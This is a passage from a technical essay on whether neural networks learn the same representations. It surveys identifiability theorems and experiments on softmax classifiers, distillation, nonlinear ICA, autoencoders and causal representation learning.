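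How much this matters for the Universality Hypothesis depends on what counts as the same abstraction. Both models sort the photos into the same four clusters, and a linear readout can pick out the cars in either. The models differ in how the categories relate to one another. In model 1, car is next to dog and opposite cat, while in model 2, car is next to cat and opposite dog.

### Two image classifiers with the same test loss

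Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, to see whether training produces such permutations. The classifiers differed only in their random seeds. Each used a ResNet18, a standard image network, to compute the embedding and a small separate network to compute the output embeddings. Both kinds of embedding had two dimensions.

All ten classifiers grouped the photos of each class into a cluster, and all placed automobiles next to trucks and cats next to dogs. Five placed airplanes next to birds, while four others placed frogs between them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that some classes look so alike that placing their clusters apart would hurt performance, while other classes could go in several positions equally well.

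Two of the classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. In one classifier's embeddings, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other's they lay between the automobiles and the horses.

The predictions of the two classifiers are not close, although this looks like the swap in the theorem. The KL divergence between them is 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. The second classifier typically gives answers drawn from the first's predictions about a third of the probability that the first gives them. So the experiment shows that networks with similar performance can have dissimilar representations, which is a weaker finding than the theorem's. The two-dimensional embeddings probably exaggerate the effect, since ten clusters around a circle have only two neighbours each, while ordinary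 classifiers have hundreds of dimensions in which to arrange their clusters.

### Distances that give unlikely answers full weight

In the exact theorem, all M of the log ratios that determine an embedding count fully, however improbable the answers are. In the KL divergence, an improbable answer hardly counts. A distance between predictions can therefore control the embeddings only if it gives the improbable answers some weight, and Nielsen and colleagues designed one that does, the *log-likelihood variance distance*. To compute it for two models p and p′:

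1. For each answer y, find how much its log ratio with the pivot y₀, ln[p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)], varies over the inputs, as a standard deviation ψ(y). Do the same for p′ to get ψ′(y).
2. Subtract ln p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) from ln p(y | x) / ψ(y), and take the standard deviation of the difference over the inputs. Repeat this with the pivot's log probabilities in place of y's.
3. Carry out both steps again with inputs and answers in each other's roles.
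4. Take the largest of the resulting numbers.

Two extra terms, with a weight of only 0.00001 in the experiments, compare the standard deviations ψ and ψ′ directly and make the result a distance in the mathematical sense. Because of the division by ψ, lengthening the output embeddings doesn't bring two models closer. For the six permuted pairs in the table above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost ten-thousandfold.

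The positive theorem uses this distance to bound the difference between two models' representations. Nielsen and colleagues write each embedding as its M log ratios, rescale each log ratio to variance 1, and find pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the models' log ratios vary together as much as possible. The dissimilarity is 1 minus the average covariance along these pairs. It runs from 0, when the rescaled log ratios match up to a rotation, to 1. If the log-likelihood variance distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε.

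Each rescaled log probability differs between the models by a quantity with standard deviation at most ε. A rescaled log ratio is the difference of two rescaled log probabilities, so it differs between the models by a quantity with standard deviation at most 2ε, and therefore variance at most 4ε². The dissimilarity is at most the square root of the product of M and the sum of the M variances, which gives the bound √(M · M · 4ε²) = 2Mε.

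Since the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). For the CIFAR-10 pair, M is 2 and the distance is about 1.55, so the bound is 6.2, which rules out nothing. For a language model with 768 dimensions, the distance would have to be below 0.00065. The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a two-dimensional model until the distance reached 0.25, where the bound is 1, the measured dissimilarity stayed below 0.1.

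They also used the distance to study the effect of network size. They drew 20,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and labeled each by its direction, so that each class was a slice of the plane and the slice opposite it. There were 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. They trained networks with three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, from twenty random seeds each, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. With four classes nearly all the networks passed, but with 18 classes too few passed at widths 16 and 32 to allow a comparison.

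With wider networks, the average distance between predictions was smaller, the representations were more similar, and both measures varied less from seed to seed. Roeder and colleagues had found the same trend in their image experiments. Wider networks may fit the data better, or their training may favour particular solutions among those that fit equally well. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would help a defender of universality answer the permutation theorem.

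In 2026 Nielsen and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the *logit distance*. It is the root mean square, over the inputs, of the ordinary distance between the two models' lists of scores, after each list is shifted to add up to zero. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation, as long as the scores vary enough in all M directions. It also guarantees that if a linear readout can find a concept in one model's embeddings, another linear readout can find it nearly as well in the other model's.

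The 2026 paper also shows that the KL divergence does bound the logit distance if every answer always has a probability of at least τ in both models. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. This condition rules out the lengthening trick, which needs probabilities that go to zero. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't be larger than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

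They tested the difference in *distillation*, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and others minimised the squared logit distance from its scores. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

| Data | Accuracy, KL student | Accuracy, logit student | Correlation with teacher, KL student | Correlation with teacher, logit student |
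|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 classes | 48.0% | 49.3% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | 93% | 92% | 0.42 | 0.99 |

The bird images were also labelled with an attribute, such as crest colour, that had 33 possible values. The teachers had learned the attributes along with the species, and linear readouts of their embeddings identified the attribute 92% of the time. The same readouts were right 72% of the time for the logit students and 6% for the KL students, compared with 3% for guessing. The KL students were slightly better than their teachers at naming the species but had lost nearly all the information about the attribute. In the teachers' outputs, that information must have been mainly in the scores of unlikely species.

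On the synthetic data and the birds, the KL students ended up further from their teachers than the logit students did, even in KL divergence, which they had trained to minimise. Some of their dissimilarity may therefore come from training that stopped short of the best fit. The experiments are small, with embeddings of 2 to 50 dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They add that the scores of unlikely answers may be noise, in which case copying them would not help a student.

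### Finite data, imperfect training and sensitivity

A trained network can fall short of an exact identifiability theorem for three reasons. Data are finite, and the model that best fits a sample is usually not the one that best fits the whole distribution. Optimisation can be imperfect, so that training stops before it finds the model that best fits even the sample. The latents can also be sensitive, meaning that a small error in fit goes with a large change in them. Finite data and imperfect optimisation determine the size of the error in fit, and sensitivity determines how much that error affects the latents. The swapped classifiers show sensitivity alone, since their construction involves no sample and no training. More data and better optimisers would bring the KL divergence of such a pair closer to zero without making their embeddings more similar.

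Most of what researchers know about finite data comes from nonlinear ICA, where the factors become identifiable if the data come in known segments and the factors' distributions differ between segments. One way to find the factors is to train a network to distinguish observations paired with their own segments from shuffled pairs. The original proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. In *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Lyu and Fu (2022) proved an error bound that requires neither assumption.

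Their measure of error is zero exactly when each true factor depends on only one learned latent. For N independent examples, its expected square is at most a constant times √(R + ν + r). R measures the flexibility of the network and r allows for an unlucky sample, and both fall as 1/√N. ν is the loss that remains because even the best network of the chosen size can't represent the right function, so more data doesn't reduce it. If ν is zero, the bound falls as 1/N^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

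A larger network lowers ν and raises R, so the bound favours a medium size for a given amount of data. Lyu and Fu tested this on mixtures of two factors, using networks 4 to 512 units wide and 5,000 or 10,000 examples. The latents carried more information about the true factors as width increased to 64, and less after that. In a second set-up, where the network matched two views of the same factors, the decline began at a width of 128 with 5,000 examples and at 256 with 10,000.

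This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that wider networks resemble each other more, because Nielsen and colleagues compared networks with other networks, while Lyu and Fu compared them with the factors that generated the data. Networks could become more alike while getting further from the true factors, but the two experiments' tasks were too different to show this happening.

Lyu and Fu assume that training finds the best fit to the sample. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derived a faster rate for the same kind of learner, at which four times as much data should halve the error. Jiang's simulations did not show this. Of fifteen configurations, the first to show any improvement with more data had an exponent of −0.0014 instead of the predicted −0.5, so four times as much data would cut the error by about 0.2%. Jiang attributes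 the discrepancy to training for a limited number of steps, and reports that diagnostic runs under favourable conditions agreed with the theory. That is plausible, but the error could also have stayed nearly flat because the theory doesn't describe these networks.

The main work on sensitivity in nonlinear ICA is *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024). It points out that some identifiability theorems are of little use when the world only almost fits the model class. Suppose a theorem identifies the mixing function within a class, but functions in the class can approximate any continuous invertible function arbitrarily well. Then one can hardly use data to distinguish the true mixing function from an approximation to a completely different one. Piecewise linear functions are such a class. They are identifiable up to a linear map when the factors are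 Gaussian, although general smooth functions are not.

In a small experiment, Buchholz and Schölkopf mixed two Gaussian factors with a piecewise linear function that approximates a swirl, a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre. A swirl doesn't change the distribution of a round Gaussian cloud, so the distribution of the observations was almost indistinguishable from that of the unmixed factors. They then started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, with the true mixing as its decoder and the inverse as its encoder. Training moved it to a plain rotation or reflection of the data. If other autoencoders have the same bias toward simple functions, their results will agree but misidentify the factors.

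For another class of mixings, Buchholz and Schölkopf obtained a guarantee that still holds, in a weaker form, when a mixing falls slightly outside the class. An earlier theorem shows that if the mixing exactly preserves lengths and angles around every point, and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, then the factors can be identified up to order and sign. Buchholz and Schölkopf use a number Θ to measure how far a mixing departs from this on average. They show that one can recover factors whose average correlation with the true ones is at least 1 − CΘ², where C doesn't depend on the mixing, so halving Θ reduces the bound on the loss of correlation to a quarter.

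To recover the true factors, the learner first picks the model that comes closest to preserving lengths and angles among all those that reproduce the data. A result from the mathematics of elastic materials implies that if a map behaves almost like a rotation near each point, then a single rotation approximates it everywhere. The learner's latents are therefore the true factors after one rotation, plus a small error. Linear ICA then undoes the rotation, and Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that the small error changes the result of ICA only slightly.

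The theorem assumes unlimited data and exactly independent factors, and the search in its first step is a difficult optimisation problem. It also applies only to learners that carry out that step. Two learners that reproduce the data perfectly can still end up with unrelated latents if they don't both favour the least distorting explanation. Real learners may have a similar bias, since several analyses of variational autoencoders have found that their loss and architecture favour a closely related property, in which the encoder's coordinate directions stay at right angles to each other.

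## Supervised models and autoencoders that recover the true factors

Learners that fit straight lines to a curve can agree exactly on a slope, even though the curve has no single slope. Recovering the factors that produced the data is a stronger condition than agreement between learners, and it would imply agreement even across model classes. If a person and a neural network each recovered the true factors, they would agree with each other.

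A theorem that learners agree also implies that they recover the true factors if the process that generated the data belongs to their model class, because that process can then be treated as another learner. Researchers have recently applied this argument to classifiers and autoencoders. The main difficulty is the assumptions they have to make about the world.

### A world that has the form of a classifier

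Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a recovery theorem for ordinary classification. They assume that images and labels arise like this:

1. Every image belongs to one class, and all classes are equally common.
2. Each class c has an arrow v_c of length 1 in d dimensions, and the differences between these arrows satisfy the diversity condition.
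3. Each image has a latent z, also an arrow of length 1. Within class c, the probability density of z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is the *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, roughly a round Gaussian cloud on the surface of a sphere, and a larger κ makes the cloud tighter.
4. A continuous function g turns z into the image x, and different latents give different images.

The theorem is that if a continuous encoder f with d outputs and a linear classifier on top of it together reach the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, then f(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A.

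This works because the assumed process has the same form as the classifier. Let d be 2 and κ be 2, and let the arrows be (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, 0) for car. An image with latent z = (0.6, 0.8) has the densities e^1.2, e^1.6 and e^−1.2 under the three classes, up to a common factor. Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule divides each density by their sum, which gives 38.7% for cat, 57.8% for dog and 3.5% for car. This is a softmax, with z as the embedding and κv_c as the output embedding of class c. A classifier with the lowest possible loss must give these same probabilities. So the classifier and the generating process are two softmax models with equal predictions, and the proof by Roeder and colleagues applies to them. The class arrows satisfy the proof's diversity assumption, and the equal log ratios imply that the classifier's output embeddings satisfy it too,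 so it doesn't have to be assumed separately for them.

This leaves the same linear ambiguity as in the theorem by Roeder and colleagues. Reizinger and colleagues get a smaller ambiguity for a related method called DIET, which gives every training image its own label and trains the network to recognise altered copies of it. If training also fixes the length of both kinds of embedding at 1, only a rotation or reflection remains. The output embeddings of all images from the same class are equal, even though training doesn't use the class labels.

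Under the second assumption, every latent direction must change the odds between some classes, so the theorem doesn't cover a factor whose distribution is the same in every class, as an object's position in the frame might be. Under the third, images of one class must vary equally in all directions around its arrow. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real classes are often unbalanced, and that an object's orientation in space doesn't have the geometry of the sphere they assume.

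### Recovery in simulations and in pictures

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the theorem on data they generated according to its assumptions, passing the latents through an invertible network to make the observables. They then measured how much of the variance in the true latents a linear readout of the learned representation explained on new data (R²).

| Latent dimensions | Classes | Distribution around the class arrow | R² |
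|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian (violates the theorem) | 99.6% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace (violates the theorem) | 85.4% |

The worst result comes from a setting that satisfies every assumption about the data. With κ = 50 the classes hardly overlap, so the network can separate them using crude features and get close to the minimum loss before it has learned the other features. The remaining gradient is weaker than the sampling noise, so training stalls. Larger batches helped in the DIET version, which fits this explanation. This is an example of the earlier point that a near-optimal loss may not produce a particular representation.

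Some violations of the assumptions do little harm. The Gaussian is close to the assumed distribution, while the Laplace distribution has fatter tails, and cutting off those tails improved recovery. Replacing up to 80% of the labels with random ones also reduced recovery only slightly, which is a little surprising because the true class probabilities then no longer have the softmax form.

Reizinger and colleagues next ran a test on standard image datasets with known factors. They trained networks only to classify the object's category, then fitted linear readouts for the other factors. The table gives the correlation between the true and predicted values for readouts from the raw pixels and from a trained ResNet18.

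| Pictures | Factor | From pixels | From the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (white shapes on black) | Size | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| dSprites | Horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | Object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot) | Horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | Elevation of the viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.78 |

These correlations are impressive, but the theorem doesn't predict them. Each of the three shapes in dSprites appears at every size and position, so neither size nor position gives any information about the shape. Three classes can also determine at most two of the embedding's 512 dimensions. The network must therefore have kept size and position for some other reason, perhaps because its architecture carries them through to the last layer. This mildly supports the Universality Hypothesis, since it suggests that training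 preserves more than the predictions require, but it is evidence about architecture and training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The last test used ImageNet-X, a set of photographs in which people marked features such as unusual darkness or an unusual pose. Linear readouts from two ordinary classifiers detected most of these features significantly better than chance. Some, such as darkness, could also be detected from the pixels or from an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues say that the marked features are probably not the true latents.

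### Decoders that preserve distances

An autoencoder has no labels, and its decoder is nonlinear, so the softmax argument does not apply. Nelson and colleagues look instead at how much the decoder distorts distances. They show statistical identifiability up to rigid motions (a rotation or reflection plus a shift), within a tolerance ε. Their argument compares two autoencoders, with encoders f and f′ and decoders g and g′.

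1. Suppose both models have the same outputs, so that g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)).
2. If the decoders are one-to-one, then f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T applies g and then the inverse of g′.
3. Suppose each decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then T does so by at most (1 + L)².
4. If the latents fill a convex region, with no holes or dents, the same limit holds for large distances.
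5. A map that nearly preserves all distances must be close to one that preserves them exactly, and in ordinary space those are the rigid motions.

The resulting tolerance is ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ, where Δ is the width of the region of latents and c_D depends only on the number of latent dimensions D.

This is a very weak numerical guarantee. In three dimensions c_D is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than the whole width of the latent region only if L is below 0.0014, which means that the decoder preserves local distances to within 0.14%. The theorem is more useful as a prediction that less distortion should bring closer agreement. Nelson and colleagues tested this with 60 pairs of autoencoders that compressed handwritten digits into two numbers, and discarded 11 pairs that reconstructed the digits badly. They controlled the distortion by making the networks more or less linear. As the distortion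 fell, the two sets of latents matched more closely after the best rigid alignment, but the networks reconstructed the digits less accurately.

Agreement doesn't require exact reconstruction. A *masked autoencoder* is given an image with some patches hidden and trained to fill them in. Its squared error is lowest when it outputs the average of all the images that could go with the visible patches. This average is unique, so perfectly trained models have the same outputs even though they can't restore the hidden patches exactly.

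The argument also applies to the intermediate layers of classifiers and language models, which the theorem about last layers doesn't cover. We can cut the network at any layer and call everything before the cut the encoder and everything after it the decoder. Nelson and colleagues end the decoder at the last hidden layer and rely on that layer being linearly identifiable. But step 1 requires equal outputs, and equal predictions make last layers equal only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch distances by any amount. The argument is safer if the decoder ends at the scores, shifted so that they add up to zero, because any two models with equal predictions share those. Either way, the decoder has to be one-to-one, which is a strong assumption for a classifier because its later layers usually discard much of the information in the earlier ones.

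### Using ICA to fix the axes

Two representations that match up to a rigid motion can still have different axes, and independent component analysis (ICA) can often align them. It first *whitens* the latents, which removes correlations between them and gives each variance 1. After whitening, two representations that differed by a linear map differ only by a rotation or reflection. ICA then rotates the points until their coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. If one rotation is clearly best, apart from the order and signs of the coordinates, both models end up with the same axes. Nelson and colleagues prove that an initial tolerance of ε becomes at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ don't depend on ε. The components don't have to be truly independent, as long as the best rotation is well defined.

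In practice, ICA removes part of the ambiguity. For pairs of pretrained models, including language models, it closed 25% to 59% of the gap between the best matching of the original coordinates and the best rigid alignment.

Nelson and colleagues add assumptions to get from agreement between learners to recovery of the true factors. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the function that generates data from them must itself nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. The inverse of the generating function can then take the place of the second encoder in the argument above, and ICA recovers the factors up to order and sign, within some tolerance.

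Nelson and colleagues illustrate the assumption about distances with a white square on a black background. Moving the square slightly to the right turns a strip of pixels white on its right side and a strip black on its left. The strips are the same size wherever the square is, so equal steps in position make equal changes in the image. If the squares also vary in size, a step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one. If the largest is four times as wide as the smallest, the stretching of distances varies by a factor of two. Real photographs are much more complicated, and the researchers say their distance conditions are hard to test directly.

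They did test the consequences on four sets of images with known factors. The score is *modularity*, which is 1 if each latent carries information about only one true factor. The specialised methods in the table are β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an added pressure towards independent latents, and QLAE, an autoencoder whose latents can take only discrete values.

| Images | Plain autoencoder | Plain autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE | QLAE |
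|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

On the rendered images, ICA made a plain autoencoder about as good as methods built to recover the true factors, although QLAE still did better. On the photographs, ICA made almost no difference. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the regularisation strength and when to stop training, as is usual in this benchmark. The scores are therefore a best case, and Locatello and colleagues' finding that good runs are hard to identify without labels still applies.

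The most practical test used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of stained cells. These images vary with the biology of the cells and with the laboratory, the microscope and the day, and biologists would like to separate the two kinds of variation. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish cells with a particular gene edited from untreated cells, and evaluated them on plates that weren't in the training data. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random edited sample above a random untreated one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the gene EIF3H, the original embeddings scored 0.682, whitening raised this to 0.724, and whitening with ICA raised it to 0.749. Whitening followed by a random rotation scored 0.725. ICA scored highest for all six genes, though its advantage over whitening alone ranged from 0.004 to 0.025.

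A rotation doesn't add or remove information, but the classifiers were built from decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time and so do better when single coordinates carry the biological signal. The comparison with random rotations suggests that ICA finds unusually good axes for this. ICA also concentrated the signal in fewer coordinates. Nobody knows the true factors behind these images, however, so the experiment can't show that each axis corresponds to one of them. The recovery theorem doesn't apply either, because masked training rules out perfect reconstruction, and Nelson and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover this case.

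### The case for convergence in self-supervised learning

If different training methods all recover the true latents, their representations must resemble one another. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, ICML 2025) applies this reasoning to *self-supervised learning*, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by solving a task made from the data themselves. The paper aims to explain the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that neural networks converge on effectively the same representation despite differences in design, training objective and type of data.

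Reizinger and colleagues' main example is SimCLR, a method that makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it, and trains a network to recognise that they belong together. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that a network that optimises SimCLR's objective recovers the latents, provided that the latents are spread evenly over a sphere and that those of altered copies follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the original's. SimCLR, DIET and ordinary classification all minimise a cross-entropy, and there are proofs that each recovers the latents up to a linear map. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that convergence *can* emerge in self-supervised learning.

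They acknowledge how little this explains so far. The theorem assumes scatter that is equal in all directions, whereas cropping a picture changes some of its features much more than others. The theorems also generally assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They don't explain why some dimensions of a representation collapse, why initialisation matters, or why practitioners get better results when they discard a network's last few layers after training. Vision transformers resemble the other networks less, so convergence isn't universal. The researchers write that identifiability guarantees "are not valuable per se", but only so far as they describe what happens in experiments or help to develop theories that do.

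They point out that methods without an identifiability theorem often learn representations much like those of methods that have one, and they take this as a sign that some of the methods without a theorem are identifiable too. That may be right, but the similarity could also come from something the methods share that the theorems leave out, such as the same training images or similar architectures.

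The theorems are also hard to combine. SimCLR's theorem assumes latents that spread evenly over the sphere, while the theorem for classifiers assumes latents that cluster around class vectors. Both assumptions could be nearly true of the same latents if the clusters were so many and so broad that they blurred together. Otherwise the two theorems have different "true latents", and two methods could each satisfy their own theorem without learning similar representations. Nelson and colleagues similarly criticize existing theory for requiring different assumptions about the data for different models. They hope that a condition on distances, which doesn't depend on the type of data or model, might do better.

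### Two descriptions of the same colours

According to all of these recovery theorems, the learned factors are the world's factors if the world fits certain assumptions. Colour is a good test of that inference. Reizinger and colleagues use it in *Position* to explain equivalence classes, because a rendering program can describe colours by red, green and blue (RGB) or by hue, saturation and value (HSV) and produce the same images.

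Suppose that a program draws coloured squares, choosing red, green and blue independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The hue, saturation and value (HSV) of these colours are then also independent of one another. (Hue is uniform around the colour wheel, while saturation and value are more likely to be high than low.) A second program that chooses hue, saturation and value independently could therefore produce the same squares in the same proportions, even though its factors are different. For example, changing the hue from 30° to 150° in the second program turns an orange with RGB values (1, 0.5, 0) into a green with RGB values (0, 1, 0.5), which would require changing all three factors in the first program.

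The assumption about distances can distinguish between these descriptions, though independence can't. If the image files store RGB values, equal steps in red make equal changes in the file, but equal steps in hue do not. An autoencoder that satisfies the assumptions will then find red, green and blue, even if the second program made the squares. If we keep the same squares but convert the files to HSV, equal steps in hue make equal changes in the file, except where the colour wheel closes at 360°, and the same kind of autoencoder will find hue, saturation and value.

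The theorems guarantee recovery of the true factors only if the data came from a process of the assumed kind. As in the earlier example with uniform factors, tests on the data can show only that this is possible.

This weakens the hope that the true factors can link a person and a network. Eyes don't encode colour the way image files do, so the person and the network could each pass every available test of their own assumptions and still settle on different factors. To find out which program made the squares, someone would have to move one of its controls and see what changes, and a collection of finished squares doesn't contain that information.

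## Causal learners that see different interventions

Moving one of a program's controls is an *intervention*. A learner that sees the effects of interventions can recover more than a learner that sees only finished pictures, and how much more depends on which variables the interventions target. Researchers in *causal representation learning* study how to recover both the latents and the causal relations between them from raw observations such as pixels.

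They usually describe the causal relations with a *structural causal model*, in which a rule computes each latent's value from the latents that directly affect it (its *parents*) and its own random noise term. An arrow runs from each parent to its child, and the arrows never form a loop. A latent's *descendants* are all the latents reachable from it by following the arrows.

### Pairs of images with one change between them

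Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, proved that learners can recover such a model from pairs of images. Each pair arises like this:

1. Draw the noise terms, compute every latent, and turn the latents into an image with a smooth, invertible function.
2. Choose one latent at random, or none, as the target of an intervention. Give it a new random value that doesn't depend on its parents.
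3. Keep the noise terms of all the other latents, recompute their values so that the change reaches the target's descendants, and make the second image.

The learner sees both images, but nobody tells it which latent was the target.

The theorem compares two models with the same number of real-valued latents, in which each latent is sometimes the only target of an intervention. If both models give the same distribution over pairs, their latents and the arrows between them match one to one, up to the order of the latents and a smooth, invertible change of scale for each. Unlike the softmax theorem, this theorem doesn't allow one learner's latents to be mixtures of the other's, but it does allow nonlinear changes of scale.

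The proof relies on the target's new value being independent of the scene before the intervention. Suppose one learner has a latent for temperature, and the other learner's matching latent also depends slightly on light. When an intervention resets the temperature, the second latent's new value would generally depend on the old light level. But this latent is the target in the second learner's own model, so its new value must be independent of everything before the intervention. That is possible only if the light level changes how temperature maps to the latent without changing the distribution of the latent's new values. The only smooth, invertible maps of the number line that preserve a distribution are the one that changes nothing and a single one that reverses the order, so the mapping can't vary gradually with the light.

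Brehmer and colleagues tested this on simulated data, using variational autoencoders with a built-in causal structure. They measured disentanglement with a score that is 1 when each learned latent corresponds to a single true one. Their models scored 0.99 on a two-variable toy problem, 0.99 on images of an object under a spotlight, and 0.97 on images of a robot arm touching a circuit of lights. A similar autoencoder that assumed independent latents scored 0.35, 0.82 and 0.34, although it inferred the target of each intervention just as well. The method worked with up to about ten latents. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

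### Interventions that change several variables at once

In many systems, we cannot change each variable separately. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) keep the same kind of pairs but let each intervention target a set of latents. The learner may then recover only a coarser causal model, and their theorem specifies how coarse.

They call model M coarser than model M′, or an *abstraction* of it, if one can sort the latents of M′ into groups, one for each latent of M, so that arrows between groups become arrows in M and each latent of M has the same distribution as a sum of functions of the latents in its group. A model is identifiable up to the abstraction M if M is an abstraction of every model in the class that gives the same pairs.

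To find the groups:

1. List the sets of latents that interventions sometimes target.
2. For each target set, find the latents that are neither in it nor descendants of anything in it. These keep their values from one image to the next, so call them the *unchanged set*.
3. Put two latents in the same group if every unchanged set contains both of them or neither.

According to the theorem, the learner can recover the causal model whose variables are these groups. The model has an arrow between two groups wherever an arrow connects their members, and these arrows never form a loop.

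Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with five latents and the target sets {3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. In their graph, latent 4 is a descendant of 3, which is a descendant of 5. The unchanged set is {1, 2, 5} for the first two target sets and {1, 2} for the third, so the groups are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Latent 5 gets its own group even though no intervention targets it alone.

A second theorem shows that the learner can also recover some single latents. If all the target sets with the same unchanged set have exactly one latent in common, and that latent is a real number, the learner can recover it. Here {3} and {3, 4} have only latent 3 in common, so the learner can recover it separately from 4, though without learning how the two affect each other.

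The definition of an abstraction is weaker than it may look, because a suitable function can turn any continuous distribution into any other, so it is easy for two distributions to match. For two learners to share a group in a useful sense, each should be able to compute its own latents in that group from the other's.

The theorem also seems to need a further condition, because the noise of untargeted latents stays the same within a pair. Suppose temperature is heater power plus noise, T = H + E, and interventions target only H. Both H and T change, so the theorem puts them in one group. A second model, with latents H and E and no arrow between them, produces exactly the same pairs, since an intervention changes H and leaves E alone. If the second model is the true one, the theorem implies that every model with these pairs reduces to two groups with no arrow between them, but the first model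 doesn't. This particular ambiguity disappears if every model in the class resets all the descendants of its targets along with the targets.

Li and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed the problem, because they mixed the latents with a random rotation, and a rotation can't turn T into E while leaving H unchanged. If a rotation doesn't mix other latents into a group, it also doesn't mix that group into the others, which makes separation easier than it would be in general. The data came from linear models with Gaussian noise, and the fitted models had the same form. When they fit well enough, the map between the true and learned latents approximately stayed within the predicted groups. Li and colleagues describe the experiment as a small toy problem and leave practical learning methods to future work.

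### Two learners in a greenhouse

An example with four latent variables shows how two learners can group the same world differently. In a greenhouse, light affects temperature, both affect humidity, and all three affect how much the plants wilt. The variables are Gaussian, the effects are linear, and four sensors each record a different weighted sum of all four variables. The learners see pairs of sensor readings. Their model classes assume linear mixing and interventions that reset everything downstream of their targets.

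Learner A sees one kind of intervention, in which the staff reset the humidity and bring in new plants. Learner B sees two kinds. In one, the staff only bring in new plants. In the other, they also reset the temperature and humidity with an air conditioner.

Each learned latent is a weighted sum of the true ones. Two of learner A's latents stay the same in every pair, so they can't include humidity or wilting, which change. Its other two latents take new values that must be independent of the old scene, so they can't include light or temperature. Learner A has therefore separated {light, temperature} from {humidity, wilting}.

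The learner can't identify the variables any further, because it could replace temperature with light + temperature, adjust the arrows, and get the same distribution of pairs. If the staff's resets give humidity and wilting independent Gaussian values with equal variance, the learner could also replace those two variables with their sum and difference, just as it could rotate two Gaussian factors.

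For learner B, new plants leave three latents unchanged, so those three contain no wilting. The fourth takes a new independent value, so it contains only wilting. When the staff use the air conditioner, only light stays the same. One of the three latents must then be light alone, and the other two can contain only temperature and humidity.

| Learner | Variables that the staff reset together | Groups it can separate |
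|---|---|---|
| A | humidity and wilting | {light, temperature}, {humidity, wilting} |
| B | wilting; or temperature, humidity and wilting | {light}, {temperature, humidity}, {wilting} |
| A learner that sees all three kinds | any of the above | {light}, {temperature}, {humidity}, {wilting} |

Learner A separates temperature from humidity but not from light, and learner B separates temperature from light but not from humidity. They have no group in common, and the only coarser grouping compatible with both puts all four variables together. A learner that sees all three kinds of intervention separates every variable, even though wilting is the only one the staff ever reset by itself. Brehmer and colleagues' theorem assumes that every latent variable is sometimes the only target, so that condition is sufficient but not necessary here.

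The linear mixing matters in this example. If the mixing were nonlinear, learner A could rotate its pair of latents for humidity and wilting by an angle that depended on the light. The reset values would keep the same rotationally symmetric Gaussian distribution and so stay independent of the old scene, but the pair would also carry some information about the light.

### Groupings that nest and groupings that conflict

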